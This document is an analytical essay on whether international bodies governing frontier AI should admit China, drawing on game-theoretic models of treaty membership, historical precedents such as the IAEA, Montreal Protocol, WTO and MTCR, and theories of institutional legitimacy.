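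A body that has to restrain every state capable of building advanced AI will need to keep adding members after China. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, developers in many countries will eventually be able to build models that only American and Chinese companies can build at first.

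### Why a state may prefer to stay outside

Because of the free-rider problem, a state can do better by refusing to join an agreement even when its membership is necessary. It benefits from the safety that other states provide without sharing any of the burden.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how much countries can achieve together when no outside authority can enforce their agreement. Such an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

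Suppose ten states each decide whether to adopt a safety measure. A state that adopts it loses 3.5 units, and all ten states, including that one, gain 1. No state will act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

Suppose some countries form an agreement. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains that economists often assume the members choose whatever gives them the greatest net benefit as a group. If a measure adopted by one member costs 3.5 and is worth 1 to each member, it is worth 3 to a group of three and 4 to a group of four. A group of three will therefore not act, but a group of four will.

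| Number of members | Do the members act? | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | Yes | 6.5 | No outsiders |

A group acts and stays together only if it has exactly four members. No member of a group of four would leave, because the other three would then stop acting and its gain would fall from 0.5 to zero. A fifth state wouldn't join, because it gets 4 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member. A group of five would shrink, because any member could get 4 instead of 1.5 by leaving.

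*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick. Members do more when a state joins and less when one leaves, although doing less also hurts them. In the example, the stick works only on the four, because each knows that the others will stop if it leaves.

Each of the six outsiders gains eight times as much as each of the four members who contribute. All ten states together gain 26, out of a possible 65. With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, the stable group would still have four members, and the total gain would be about 4% of what was possible. In Barrett's own models, too, agreements of this kind achieve little when many countries share the resource. Every state would also rather be an outsider, so even the agreement among four may be slow to form while each waits for others to join.

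Frontier AI is in some ways an easier case than the climate, because so few states host the leading developers. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives the example of pollution in the Great Lakes, which only the United States and Canada share. Each can credibly threaten to stop its clean-up if the other stops, because neither wants to go on alone. With more parties, those who carry out the threat lose more by suspending their cooperation, so a potential cheat has less reason to believe them. An agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI would resemble the Great Lakes case more than a global climate treaty. But each government would have to notice quickly when the other cheated, which is harder with data centres than with a lake.

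The incentive to free ride also shrinks if a safety measure benefits the state that adopts it. If the measure in the example were worth 4 to that state, it would act without a treaty. A Chinese or American government would have this reason to regulate if it expected a serious accident to hurt its own people first. It would have less reason if it expected most of the harm to fall abroad, or if it thought leading in AI was worth the risk.

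### Making outsiders pay

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed an agreement designed to make joining the better choice. Members would all keep a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Nordhaus calls this a club, but any country that accepts the carbon price can join without the other members' approval.

In the example of the ten states, an outsider is 2.5 better off staying out of a group that acts than joining it, whatever the group's size. If the group has four members, for instance, the outsider gets 4 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. A penalty of more than 2.5 on every outsider would make joining worthwhile, and the group would grow from four members to all ten states.

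Full membership is harder to reach if the penalty on outsiders depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of only 0.3 on an outsider. Nine members can then impose 2.7, which is enough to bring in the tenth, but four can impose only 1.2, which is too little to make anyone join. A complete group would therefore hold together, but a small one would never grow into it by adding one state at a time.

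Nordhaus tested his proposal in a model of the world economy with fifteen regions. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price he tried. He also estimated whether the United States would gain by joining if the other rich countries had already joined and set a carbon price of $25 a ton. It would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if the tariff were 4%. With the tariff, staying out would mean losing from tariffs on its exports and missing the gains from charging tariffs to others.

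The method had limits even in the model. At a carbon price of $100 a ton, many regions preferred to pay the penalty, and even a 10% tariff, the highest Nordhaus tested, did not bring them all in. An outsider also faced fewer tariffs when few regions joined, so the penalty was weakest when new members were most needed. China joined in 63% of the combinations of carbon price and tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union and an average of 68% across all regions.

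An AI agreement would need a penalty that hurts outsiders but does little harm to members. Nordhaus stresses that the penalty should be separate from the problem the agreement is meant to solve. Members that punished an outsider by relaxing their own safety rules would endanger themselves. Tariffs avoid this, and so might restrictions on advanced chips, on access to frontier models or on entry to the members' markets. Such measures still cost members money, because companies lose sales when their governments forbid them to trade.

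The American restrictions on chips give China little reason to join any international AI body. The United States imposed them for reasons of its own, and none of the main bodies offers to lift them in exchange for membership, so China already faces the penalty and could not escape it by joining. China could also retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not, and he wanted changes to trade law that would forbid them to. That assumption is doubtful for China, which trades on a large enough scale to hurt the members in return. A penalty could probably push a middle-sized economy into an AI agreement much more easily than it could push China.

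Members can also pay a reluctant state to join. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined payments to developing countries with trade restrictions on outsiders. Barrett considers payments useful where countries stand to gain very different amounts. Nordhaus is warier, because once states start to divide a surplus they may never stop bargaining over it. In his example, three regions share a gain of 300 equally, at 100 each, and decide by majority. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then offer one of them a better deal, and a new majority can overturn any division in the same way. This problem seems less serious for AI if members offer a state access to something specific, such as a model or a quantity of computing power, and settle the terms once, when it joins.

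### Breadth and depth

Adding a member changes how many states follow the rules, and it may also change the rules themselves. The breadth of an agreement is the number of states it covers, and its depth is how far it makes them depart from what they would have done without it. Many scholars and diplomats believe that more of one means less of the other, because a reluctant state will sign only a text that requires little of it.

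With two of the three states with frontier developers in the body and strict rules, the joint risk was about 3.0% a year. Suppose the third state will join only if everyone accepts looser rules, under which each state's risk is 1% rather than 0.5%. The joint risk is then 1 − 0.99³, which is also about 3.0%. Admitting the third state therefore makes the world safer if the looser rules keep each state's risk below 1%, but above that the two would do better to go ahead without it.

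Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the pessimistic view to an assumption that all members must adopt an identical policy. He explains it with a model by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Eleven states are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, and the members vote on one limit for everybody. Under simple majority voting, the middle member's preferred limit wins, so admitting more reluctant states loosens the limit. The middle member is the sixth state if all eleven belong, but the third if only the five keenest do, which makes the limit much stricter.

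Governments often don't need a single limit for all members. Gilligan notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave each country its own target for emissions, and he builds a model in which the members bargain over separate obligations. In his numerical example, without a treaty, four states would each pollute 1 unit and a fifth would pollute 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to about 3.5, and including the fifth cuts it to about 2.2.

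Most members make deeper cuts in the larger treaty, which includes the heavy polluter. The heavy polluter gets easy terms and cuts only to 1.34, but its cut is worth so much to the other four that three of them agree to go down to 0.11, when they would have stopped at 0.33 without it. The fourth, which proposes the treaty, uses its position to keep slightly more for itself.

The same point holds for the three AI states. If the first two keep their strict rules and the third accepts a looser set that lowers its risk only from 2% to 1.5%, the joint risk falls from about 3.0% to 2.5%. Any improvement by the newcomer lowers the joint risk, as long as the others do not relax their own rules to match.

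Gilligan acknowledges that his result depends on assuming that the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so no state can refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint. Without that rule, the heavy polluter in his example would rather stay outside and pollute freely while the others cut back, and Barrett's problem would return. Gilligan shows that a broad agreement need not be shallow, but not that states will join it.

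Whether including China would mean weaker AI obligations depends largely on whether those obligations can vary by country. Limits on the total computing power used for training could differ, as Kyoto's targets did, and so could deadlines or the number of inspections each state accepts. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would be harder to vary, because one exception would defeat it. Members would need a single rule, and if China would accept only a weak one, they would have to choose between including China and adopting a stronger rule.

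Easier terms for China would also be hard to defend in Washington. American companies would complain that their main competitors had lighter duties, and the complaint would be reasonable if business moved to China as a result. A middle course is to vary the incentives instead of the duties. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, however hard it is for each to comply. Separate bilateral deals avoid this waste but require many more negotiations. Only a few states are at the frontier of AI, so the extra negotiations might be manageable.

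The evidence from actual agreements is mixed. Gilligan points out that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 invited states widely and soon admitted India, then one of the most protectionist countries. He finds no sign that they debated a trade-off between breadth and depth. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect the trade-off when a large group of states makes its first trade agreement, but not in follow-up agreements, because the members of a large first agreement want such different things. The order in which states enter may therefore matter as much as their number.

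Part of the disagreement is about how to measure depth. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the usual view too simple because depth has several dimensions, including how specific an agreement is, and a treaty might be deep in one and shallow in another. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, which examines the world trade regime, distinguishes the cooperation a regime is supposed to promote from the cooperation visible in members' behaviour. The Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not sign, was deeper on paper than the Bletchley Declaration, which China did sign. Whether it was deeper in practice depends on what its signatories did afterwards.

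A shallow agreement can also have a large membership that grows over time, according to *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021), which assumes that signatories cooperate only in part. This offers some support for starting with modest duties that China would accept, but such duties wouldn't help much where they leave the main danger in place.

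### When states restrict membership

The models considered so far describe what would happen if a given set of states cooperated. Political scientists have also tried to explain which states founders let in. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) assume that governments design institutions deliberately, to advance their own goals. They identify five features that founders choose, and treat membership as separate from control, which includes voting rules. The UN's founders, for instance, admitted many states but gave only a few a veto.

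There are three conjectures about how states set membership. The first is that they restrict it more when the enforcement problem is severe, so that members have strong incentives to cheat. The second is that they restrict it more when they are uncertain about one another's preferences. The third is that they make it more inclusive when the distribution problem is severe, which means they disagree about which of several possible agreements to choose because each would divide the gains differently.

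The enforcement conjecture is easiest to understand for benefits that members can keep to themselves. A group that shares secret information about weaknesses in AI systems can shut out a state that would misuse it, and that state then goes without the information. This points towards excluding China from bodies that share sensitive models or the results of security tests. The conjecture applies less well to limits on dangerous development. An excluded China would escape the limits and still benefit from everyone else's restraint, so exclusion would reward the behaviour it was meant to punish. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an imagined negotiation over trade in cloned human organs, where one practical reason they give for admitting more states is that those left out might evade or undermine the rules.

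Founders who are unsure what other states want have reason to restrict membership, because some states might join in order to obstruct. A demanding entry condition can help to identify those states if it deters them but not sincere applicants. This matters for China, whose signatures at the AI summits revealed little about its intentions. Whether China accepted a duty to let outside experts test frontier models before release would reveal more than its signature on another declaration. The condition would have to apply to every member, and American companies and security agencies might find it as unwelcome as Chinese ones would.

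By contrast, the distribution conjecture supports a larger membership, which gives negotiators more interests to trade, so that a state that loses on one point can gain on another. China wants advanced chips and a larger say in setting rules. The United States and its allies want limits on dangerous models and a way to check them. Many developing countries want affordable access to the technology. A body that includes them all has more possible bargains than a group of allies who mostly want the same things, but it also has more states that can hold up a deal.

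Governments' choices so far fit the conjectures reasonably well. Britain limited its 2023 discussion of model testing to security partners, while WAICO, which is largely about access to AI, presents itself as open to all. But the rivalry between the United States and China would explain the same facts without any theory of design. The fit also doesn't show that the founders chose well, since Koremenos and colleagues mainly aim to explain what states do. States that restrict membership because they fear cheating may exclude the state whose cheating would do the most harm.

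## Earlier bodies that admitted or excluded a rival

Governments have had to decide whether to admit rivals to earlier international bodies on nuclear energy, the ozone layer, trade, missiles and large scientific projects. The founders of those bodies set very different terms of membership, and several of the rivals did not behave as the founders expected.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

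President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953. The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and carries out inspections as part of a system of checks called safeguards. *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Fischer, 1997) is an insider's account. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there for more than twenty years.

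The Soviet Union at first dismissed the idea. It wanted states to renounce nuclear weapons before anything else, and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov objected that the plan would spread weapons-grade material around the world. In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead anyway. It began drafting a statute with seven friendly governments, intending to set up the agency before inviting other states. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955 and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235 to the agency.

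The Soviet Union joined the International Atomic Energy Agency on light terms. According to Fischer, members had only to pay their share of the costs, and had to accept safeguards only if they received help from the agency. Soviet negotiators still tried to limit the agency's budget and responsibilities, and gave some support to India's attempts to weaken the safeguards. The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of these attempts.

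The prospect of Soviet membership also affected American plans for the agency. Eisenhower had proposed a bank to which the nuclear powers would contribute material from their military stockpiles. American officials dropped this idea when they expected the Soviet Union to stay out and partly revived it when the Soviet Union joined, but the bank was never set up. Many members of Congress wanted the United States to supply friendly countries directly, so that American material would not reach the Soviet Union or its allies through the agency.

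Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency became important only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to look for common ground on nuclear arms. Both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, and they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards. The agency's members then agreed on a new inspection system by consensus in less than a year. This would probably have taken longer if the two superpowers had not already worked together in Vienna for over a decade.

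China's entry took much longer. The United States gathered enough votes to keep the Beijing government out until 1971, when the agency's board recognised it as China's representative. Beijing did not apply until 1983, nineteen years after its first nuclear test. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1984) shows that members approved the application by acclamation. The Chinese delegate accepted the statute but said that his government still considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory. The American delegate welcomed the fact that every country with a significant nuclear programme would now be a member. China's membership took effect on 1 January 1984, and by June the board had given it one of the seats for the most advanced nuclear states, according to the IAEA.

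China took on further duties gradually. Its agreement to open some civilian plants to inspectors took effect in 1989, it agreed in 1991 to report its nuclear exports, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency may have encouraged these steps, but China also wanted foreign nuclear technology, and suppliers wanted assurances before they sold it. The US Congressional Research Service (2005) still listed Chinese nuclear sales to Pakistan among its concerns two decades after China joined the agency.

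An AI inspectorate would have a harder task than the IAEA, which counts physical material that is scarce and difficult to make. Even so, Iraq carried out important parts of a secret weapons programme behind an earth bank at a site that IAEA inspectors were visiting.

The agency also inspects mainly states without nuclear weapons. Its remit did not cover the American, Soviet and Chinese weapons programmes, and up to 1997 it could afford to inspect only a few of the civilian plants that each nuclear-armed state offered. An AI body would have to start by inspecting the rivals' own laboratories. The IAEA is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China jointly restraining other countries than for either of them letting inspectors in.

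### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosols. China and India used little of these chemicals per person, but both expected to make many more refrigerators, which could have cancelled out other countries' cuts.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol* let developing countries delay compliance by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year. To put pressure on outsiders, Article 4 required parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties by the start of 1990. Restrictions on products containing the chemicals were to follow. China and India still stayed out and asked for money and technology.

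China and India attended the June 1990 meeting in London as non-parties, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The parties created a three-year, $160 million fund to help developing countries change their industries, and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined. They also amended the treaty, and UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* acknowledges that developing countries need special provision and links their capacity to comply with the delivery of money and technology. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

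*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) attributes the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on transferring technology. The timing seems to support this, since China and India stayed out for three years under the threat of trade restrictions and joined within two years of the fund's creation. But the import ban had only just begun in 1990 and the restrictions on products were still to come, so the fund made joining cheaper just as the trade rules were making it more expensive to stay out. With only two countries to go by, nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone.

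The donors were slow to pay what they had promised. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a complaint in 1992 that a great many countries had not paid their contributions. China still ended nearly all its CFC production in 2007, before the 2010 deadline, and every UN member state has since ratified the Montreal Protocol.

The one serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

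Scientists discovered that breach by measuring the air in other countries, but they have no comparable way to detect a dangerous AI model being trained in a data centre. The ozone agreement was also easier for industry, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up. AI developers have no equally useful substitute for a frontier model that avoids its risks. In 1990, a modest fund and access to rich countries' markets mattered a great deal to China, but its AI industry has much less need of foreign money today.

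### The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade rules and settles disputes between its members. If a member loses a case and does not comply, the winner may get permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. China took fifteen years to join. According to the WTO working party on its entry, the talks began with China's request in July 1986 to resume its place in the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. China applied to the WTO itself in December 1995 and became a member in December 2001.

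The protocol attached to the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) placed obligations on China that most other members did not have. China promised to publish its trade rules, let independent tribunals review official decisions, apply the rules uniformly across its provinces and end duties on most exports. For twelve years, other WTO members could use a special procedure to limit sudden surges of Chinese imports. For fifteen years, they could disregard Chinese prices and costs when deciding whether a product was being sold unfairly cheaply, which made it easier to impose high anti-dumping duties.

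China also had to undergo a special review every year for eight years, and a final one in the tenth year. Several WTO committees each conducted a review in their own field, as the WTO's *Annual Transitional Review Mandated in Paragraph 18 of the Protocol of Accession* (2002) explains. The council on trade in goods discussed the first review at four meetings before conducting it in November 2002, according to the WTO's *Report of the Council for Trade in Goods on China's Transitional Review* (2002). The reviews could lead to recommendations but not penalties, so members with a serious complaint had to use the ordinary disputes procedure.

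The United States and China disagree about whether China kept the promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. In January 2018 the United States Trade Representative told Congress that America had been wrong to support China's entry on terms that failed to secure an open, market-oriented trade system. China's government replied in a white paper later that year that it had honoured all its commitments.

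The two governments were partly judging different things. China cut its average tariff from about 15% to below 10%, as it had promised, and usually withdrew or changed measures after losing a case over them. In 2014, for example, it lost a case over its export limits on rare earths, metals needed for electronics, and removed the limits the following year. The stronger complaints concern subsidies, state-owned companies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. The protocol was vaguer on these issues, or proof was harder to find. American officials had expected membership to change China's economic system, but much of what they expected never became an obligation that a panel could enforce.

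China in turn argued that the special treatment of its prices should have ended in 2016, but the United States and the European Union continued to use similar methods. The United States has also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. As a result, a member that loses a case can avoid a final ruling by appealing.

The WTO depends on complaints from companies that lose money when another country breaks the rules. A laboratory that skipped a safety test might injure no one until much later, so nobody would have reason to complain. Tariffs can roughly compensate for lost trade, but not for the spread of a dangerous model. A fifteen-year negotiation would also be far too slow for frontier AI.

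### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) refused China. The G7 countries founded it in April 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as an informal association without a treaty. Its 35 members apply common guidelines to export licensing. They admit new members by consensus, so one objection can keep a country out.

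Chinese companies had exported missile parts and technology to Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and several Arab states, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS). After years of American pressure, China promised in November 2000 not to help any country develop ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of goods that would need an export licence. The list did not appear until August 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The rules China issued then mirrored those of the regime, DIIS reports.

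On 10 February 2004, China opened talks on joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, as Kerr and Boese reported in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* sets out the supporters' argument that membership would give the United States more knowledge of China's missile and space programmes and more influence over them. Opponents doubted that China enforced its own export rules. Membership would also let China block decisions, because the regime works by consensus.

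The members met in Seoul that October and did not agree to admit China, Arms Control Today reported. In 2005 they did not take up the question, according to an Arms Control Association article reposted by China Digital Times. A year later the main obstacle was alleged Chinese exports to Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK*. NTI still described the application as under review in April 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that it has stayed in contact with the regime, but also that all countries should be able to take part in making export-control rules.

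The Arms Control Association says that China has tightened its export controls and no longer sells complete missile systems, though press reports of a sale to Saudi Arabia in about 2007 cast some doubt on this. China made its pledge and issued its rules before the members turned it down, so the refusal cannot have prompted them. The hope of admission, American sanctions or both might have. China kept its rules after the refusal, but transfers of parts and technology remained a problem.

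The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar association for nuclear exports, admitted China in May 2004. China had applied that January, two weeks before the missile talks began. It later supplied Pakistan with more reactors, although the group's guidelines rule out such sales to countries that have not put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Beijing argued that an agreement made before it joined covered the sales. China's compliance was therefore incomplete in the nuclear group that admitted it as well as with the missile group that refused it. The comparison is imperfect because inspected civilian reactors alarm other governments less than missile parts do, but it suggests that membership does not decide whether a country complies.

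The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) closely resembles Western controls on advanced chips, except that China is the main target of the chip controls. It is a poorer guide to an agreement on AI safety, because its members restrict what they sell to others without limiting their own missiles, whereas an AI agreement would probably have to restrain its members' own developers. Customs officers can also stop shipments of missile parts, but not model weights sent over the internet.

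### Space stations and fusion

The United States shares one large scientific project with China but has kept it out of another, the International Space Station. The station operates under a 1998 agreement between the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states. Washington had brought Russia into the project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers employed and partly to persuade Moscow to respect the limits on missile exports. Russia agreed that year to cut back a sale of rocket-engine technology to India, with membership of the station as one of the incentives.

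China got no such offer. American officials and lawmakers worried that cooperation would help China's military, because space launchers and long-range missiles use much of the same technology. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China without special approval.

In 1992, before Russia joined the Western project, Chinese leaders approved a crewed space programme with a station as its final stage, so the plan did not originate in China's exclusion. Exclusion removed an alternative to building a station and may have strengthened support for the programme in Beijing. China launched the core of its station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and completed the planned three modules in 2022. Exclusion did not prevent China from acquiring the capability, and it is unclear whether it caused any delay.

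The fusion project ITER is building a reactor in southern France to test whether joining hydrogen nuclei can release much more energy than it takes to heat them. The American and Soviet leaders backed the idea at their Geneva summit in 1985. China entered the negotiations in 2003 and signed the agreement in 2006 as a full member, along with the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The European Union, as host, covers about 45% of the construction costs and the others about 9% each, mostly by supplying components. In return, the members share the technical results.

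The partnership has survived severe political strain, and Russia stayed in it after invading Ukraine in 2022. Progress has been slow. Under a schedule announced in 2024, research will not start until 2034, and splitting the manufacturing among seven members has made the project harder to coordinate. China has continued to develop fusion at home, where it runs one large experimental machine and is building another. China has had a national programme both when it shared an international project and when it was excluded from one.

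Fischer recounts that when Pierre Huet retired as head of the OECD's nuclear energy agency in the early 1970s, he said the success of joint projects depended on political will, scientific interest and distance from commercial use, because governments that expected an early profit would invest on their own. In 1997 Fischer described ITER as still very far from commercial, and it remains so.

Frontier AI does not meet Huet's last condition, because companies already earn billions from it. A joint laboratory to build the most capable models would therefore be unlikely to succeed, though one that studied how to detect dangerous behaviour in models might do better. AI also differs from the space station because a developer outside an AI agreement could endanger the agreement's members, whereas a separate Chinese station does not harm the crew of the international one.

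### Comparing the cases

| Body and rival | Terms of entry or refusal | What the rival did afterwards | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, Soviet Union | Founder member, with few duties beyond paying its share | Helped to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The agency mostly inspects other states |
| IAEA, China | Joined in 1984 under the ordinary statute | Accepted some inspections and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | As above |
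| Montreal Protocol, China and India | Later deadlines and a fund, with trade limits on outsiders | Both joined, and China ended most CFC production early but had a later breach | Scientists can detect breaches in the air |
| WTO, China | Extra duties and special reviews | Cut tariffs, with lasting disputes over subsidies and state companies | Injured companies can complain |
| MTCR, China | No consensus to admit it | Kept its export rules but did not end all transfers | Members do not limit their own missiles |
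| Space station, China | No offer of partnership | Built its own station, planned since 1992 | Outsiders pose little danger to members |
| ITER, China | Full member with an equal share among the non-hosts | Contributed components and kept a national programme | Fusion is far from commercial use |

These cases show that rival powers can found an inspection agency together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They also show that China keeps some agreements, including burdensome ones, though membership does not guarantee that it will. Excluding a rival does not reliably deny it a technology.

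It is far harder to establish how much difference membership made. A government usually applies to a body when it is already moving towards that body's rules. China was opening its economy when it applied to the IAEA in 1983 and asked to return to the trade agreement in 1986, and it might have adopted many of the same policies without joining either. Bodies also tend to refuse the applicants they trust least, so members would look better behaved than outsiders even if membership had no effect.

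The order of events can rule out some explanations. The missile regime's refusal came too late to explain China's export rules, and Tiangong was planned before the space station's partners could have excluded China from their 1998 agreement. But the order of events rarely proves an explanation right, as the argument over the ozone fund and the trade restrictions shows.

The cases also include only bodies that governments managed to create, so they are not a fair sample of attempts to cooperate with rivals. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, is not in the table because it failed amid the rivalry with Moscow. The cases are not independent either, because the same Chinese government took part in all of them and its decisions in different fields often reflected the same policy. Counting successes and failures would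 therefore be little help in estimating the odds for an AI body.

China's record was better on duties that were definite and visible to outsiders, such as tariffs, than on broad expectations about its economy. That is plausible for any government, because breaking a definite rule is easier to prove and more embarrassing to defend. Rivals also joined when the body could help them get something they wanted, such as reactors, export markets or a share in fusion research.

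These cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because China was much weaker than the leading members when it joined most of these bodies. The WTO's members could demand extra obligations because China badly wanted secure access to their markets. In AI, China is the main competitor to the United States. The closest precedent for admitting such a strong rival is the Soviet Union's entry into the IAEA talks in 1955, and the founders asked almost nothing of it.

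## What membership contributes to a body's legitimacy

The founders of the earlier bodies mostly asked what a rival would do if it joined or stayed out. Many governments outside the main AI clubs object instead that a few states have no right to make rules for everybody else, however good the rules may be. Guterres made a version of this objection at WAICO's launch in July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports him saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table.

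### Rights, beliefs, procedures and results

Complaints of this kind are about legitimacy, a word with two senses. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules, and in the sociological sense if the people concerned believe that it has that right. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane applied the distinction to international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). A body can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Good publicity might win trust for a body that a few governments run for their own benefit, and the public might distrust a body that has the right to make rules.

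Beliefs about legitimacy matter in practice because most AI bodies cannot compel anyone. A government that accepts a body's right to make a rule has a reason to follow it even when breaking it would benefit that government, but one that sees the body as a rich countries' club will probably follow the rule only while it is convenient.

Political scientists also distinguish two sources of legitimacy, using terms from the German scholar Fritz Scharpf. Input legitimacy comes from fair procedure, including who takes part and how they decide, while output legitimacy comes from good results. If the network of AI safety institutes developed tests that made everyone safer, it would gain output legitimacy even though most countries had no part in the work.

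Membership affects input legitimacy directly, because a government that is not a member cannot argue or vote in the body. It can also improve or worsen the body's results. A new member may bring in the developers whom the rules need to reach, or it may hold up every decision.

How much legitimacy a body needs depends on what it tries to do. Ten states that make rules for their own companies need little more than their own consent. They need more legitimacy if they expect states outside the group to follow those rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does.

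### The affected and the subjected

Democratic theorists have two main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. The affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the subjected principle gives one to everyone the resulting rules bind. Within one country, the two groups overlap so much that the choice between the principles seldom matters, but for frontier AI the groups are very different.

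Kenya, for example, has no frontier developer, but foreign AI models still affect Kenyans. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, the disease could reach Nairobi as easily as London. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It also warns that existing safeguards may not fit local patterns of use, such as scams that exploit East African mobile-money services. Under the affected principle, Kenya has a good claim to a say in how developers test and release their models.

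Under the subjected principle, Kenya's claim to a say depends on the rule. A duty to test frontier models before release would require nothing of any Kenyan company, so Kenya would have little claim to help write it. Its claim would be stronger for a ban on new frontier developers, which would leave the existing American and Chinese companies in business but bind countries like Kenya that might one day want a developer of their own. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons.

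The United States hosts several frontier developers and has a strong claim under both principles. Its companies would carry out the tests, bear the cost of any delay and face the penalties, and an accident could hurt Americans as much as anyone. The principles differ on what other countries may ask of it. Even without an international body, Kenyans have a claim to be heard on what the American government lets its companies release if being affected is enough, but not if they must be subject to the rules, because American law does not bind them.

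It is hard to limit whom the affected principle includes. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is clear what the decision is, and that depends partly on who takes part. To be sure of leaving nobody out, a body would have to include everyone whom any of its possible decisions could affect, which on most important subjects means nearly the whole world. Including everyone is less absurd for catastrophic AI risks than for American tax policy, but the principle still doesn't settle how much say each state should have. Some theorists would give each state a say in proportion to its stake, but they would then have to weigh a Kenyan's interest in surviving an epidemic against an American company's interest in billions of dollars.

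The subjected principle has the opposite fault, because a powerful group can exploit it by writing rules that formally bind only its members and then refusing to sell advanced chips to any country that ignores them. A broader reading of the principle would count that pressure as subjection, which seems right. That reading also brings the two principles closer together, because the rules affect the countries under such pressure.

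### The case for including most of the world

The argument against small clubs starts from the principle that people whom a rule binds or seriously affects should have a say in it. Rules on frontier AI would affect people nearly everywhere, and in international affairs most people can have a say only through their governments. On this view, a body that leaves out most governments has no right to make such rules, because it would be making them for people who had no say.

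Supporters of a UN-centred system rely heavily on the second step. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors came mostly from Chinese institutions, argues that countries struggle to contain AI through national regulation and that none can escape its effects. The governments at Bletchley had already accepted much of this.

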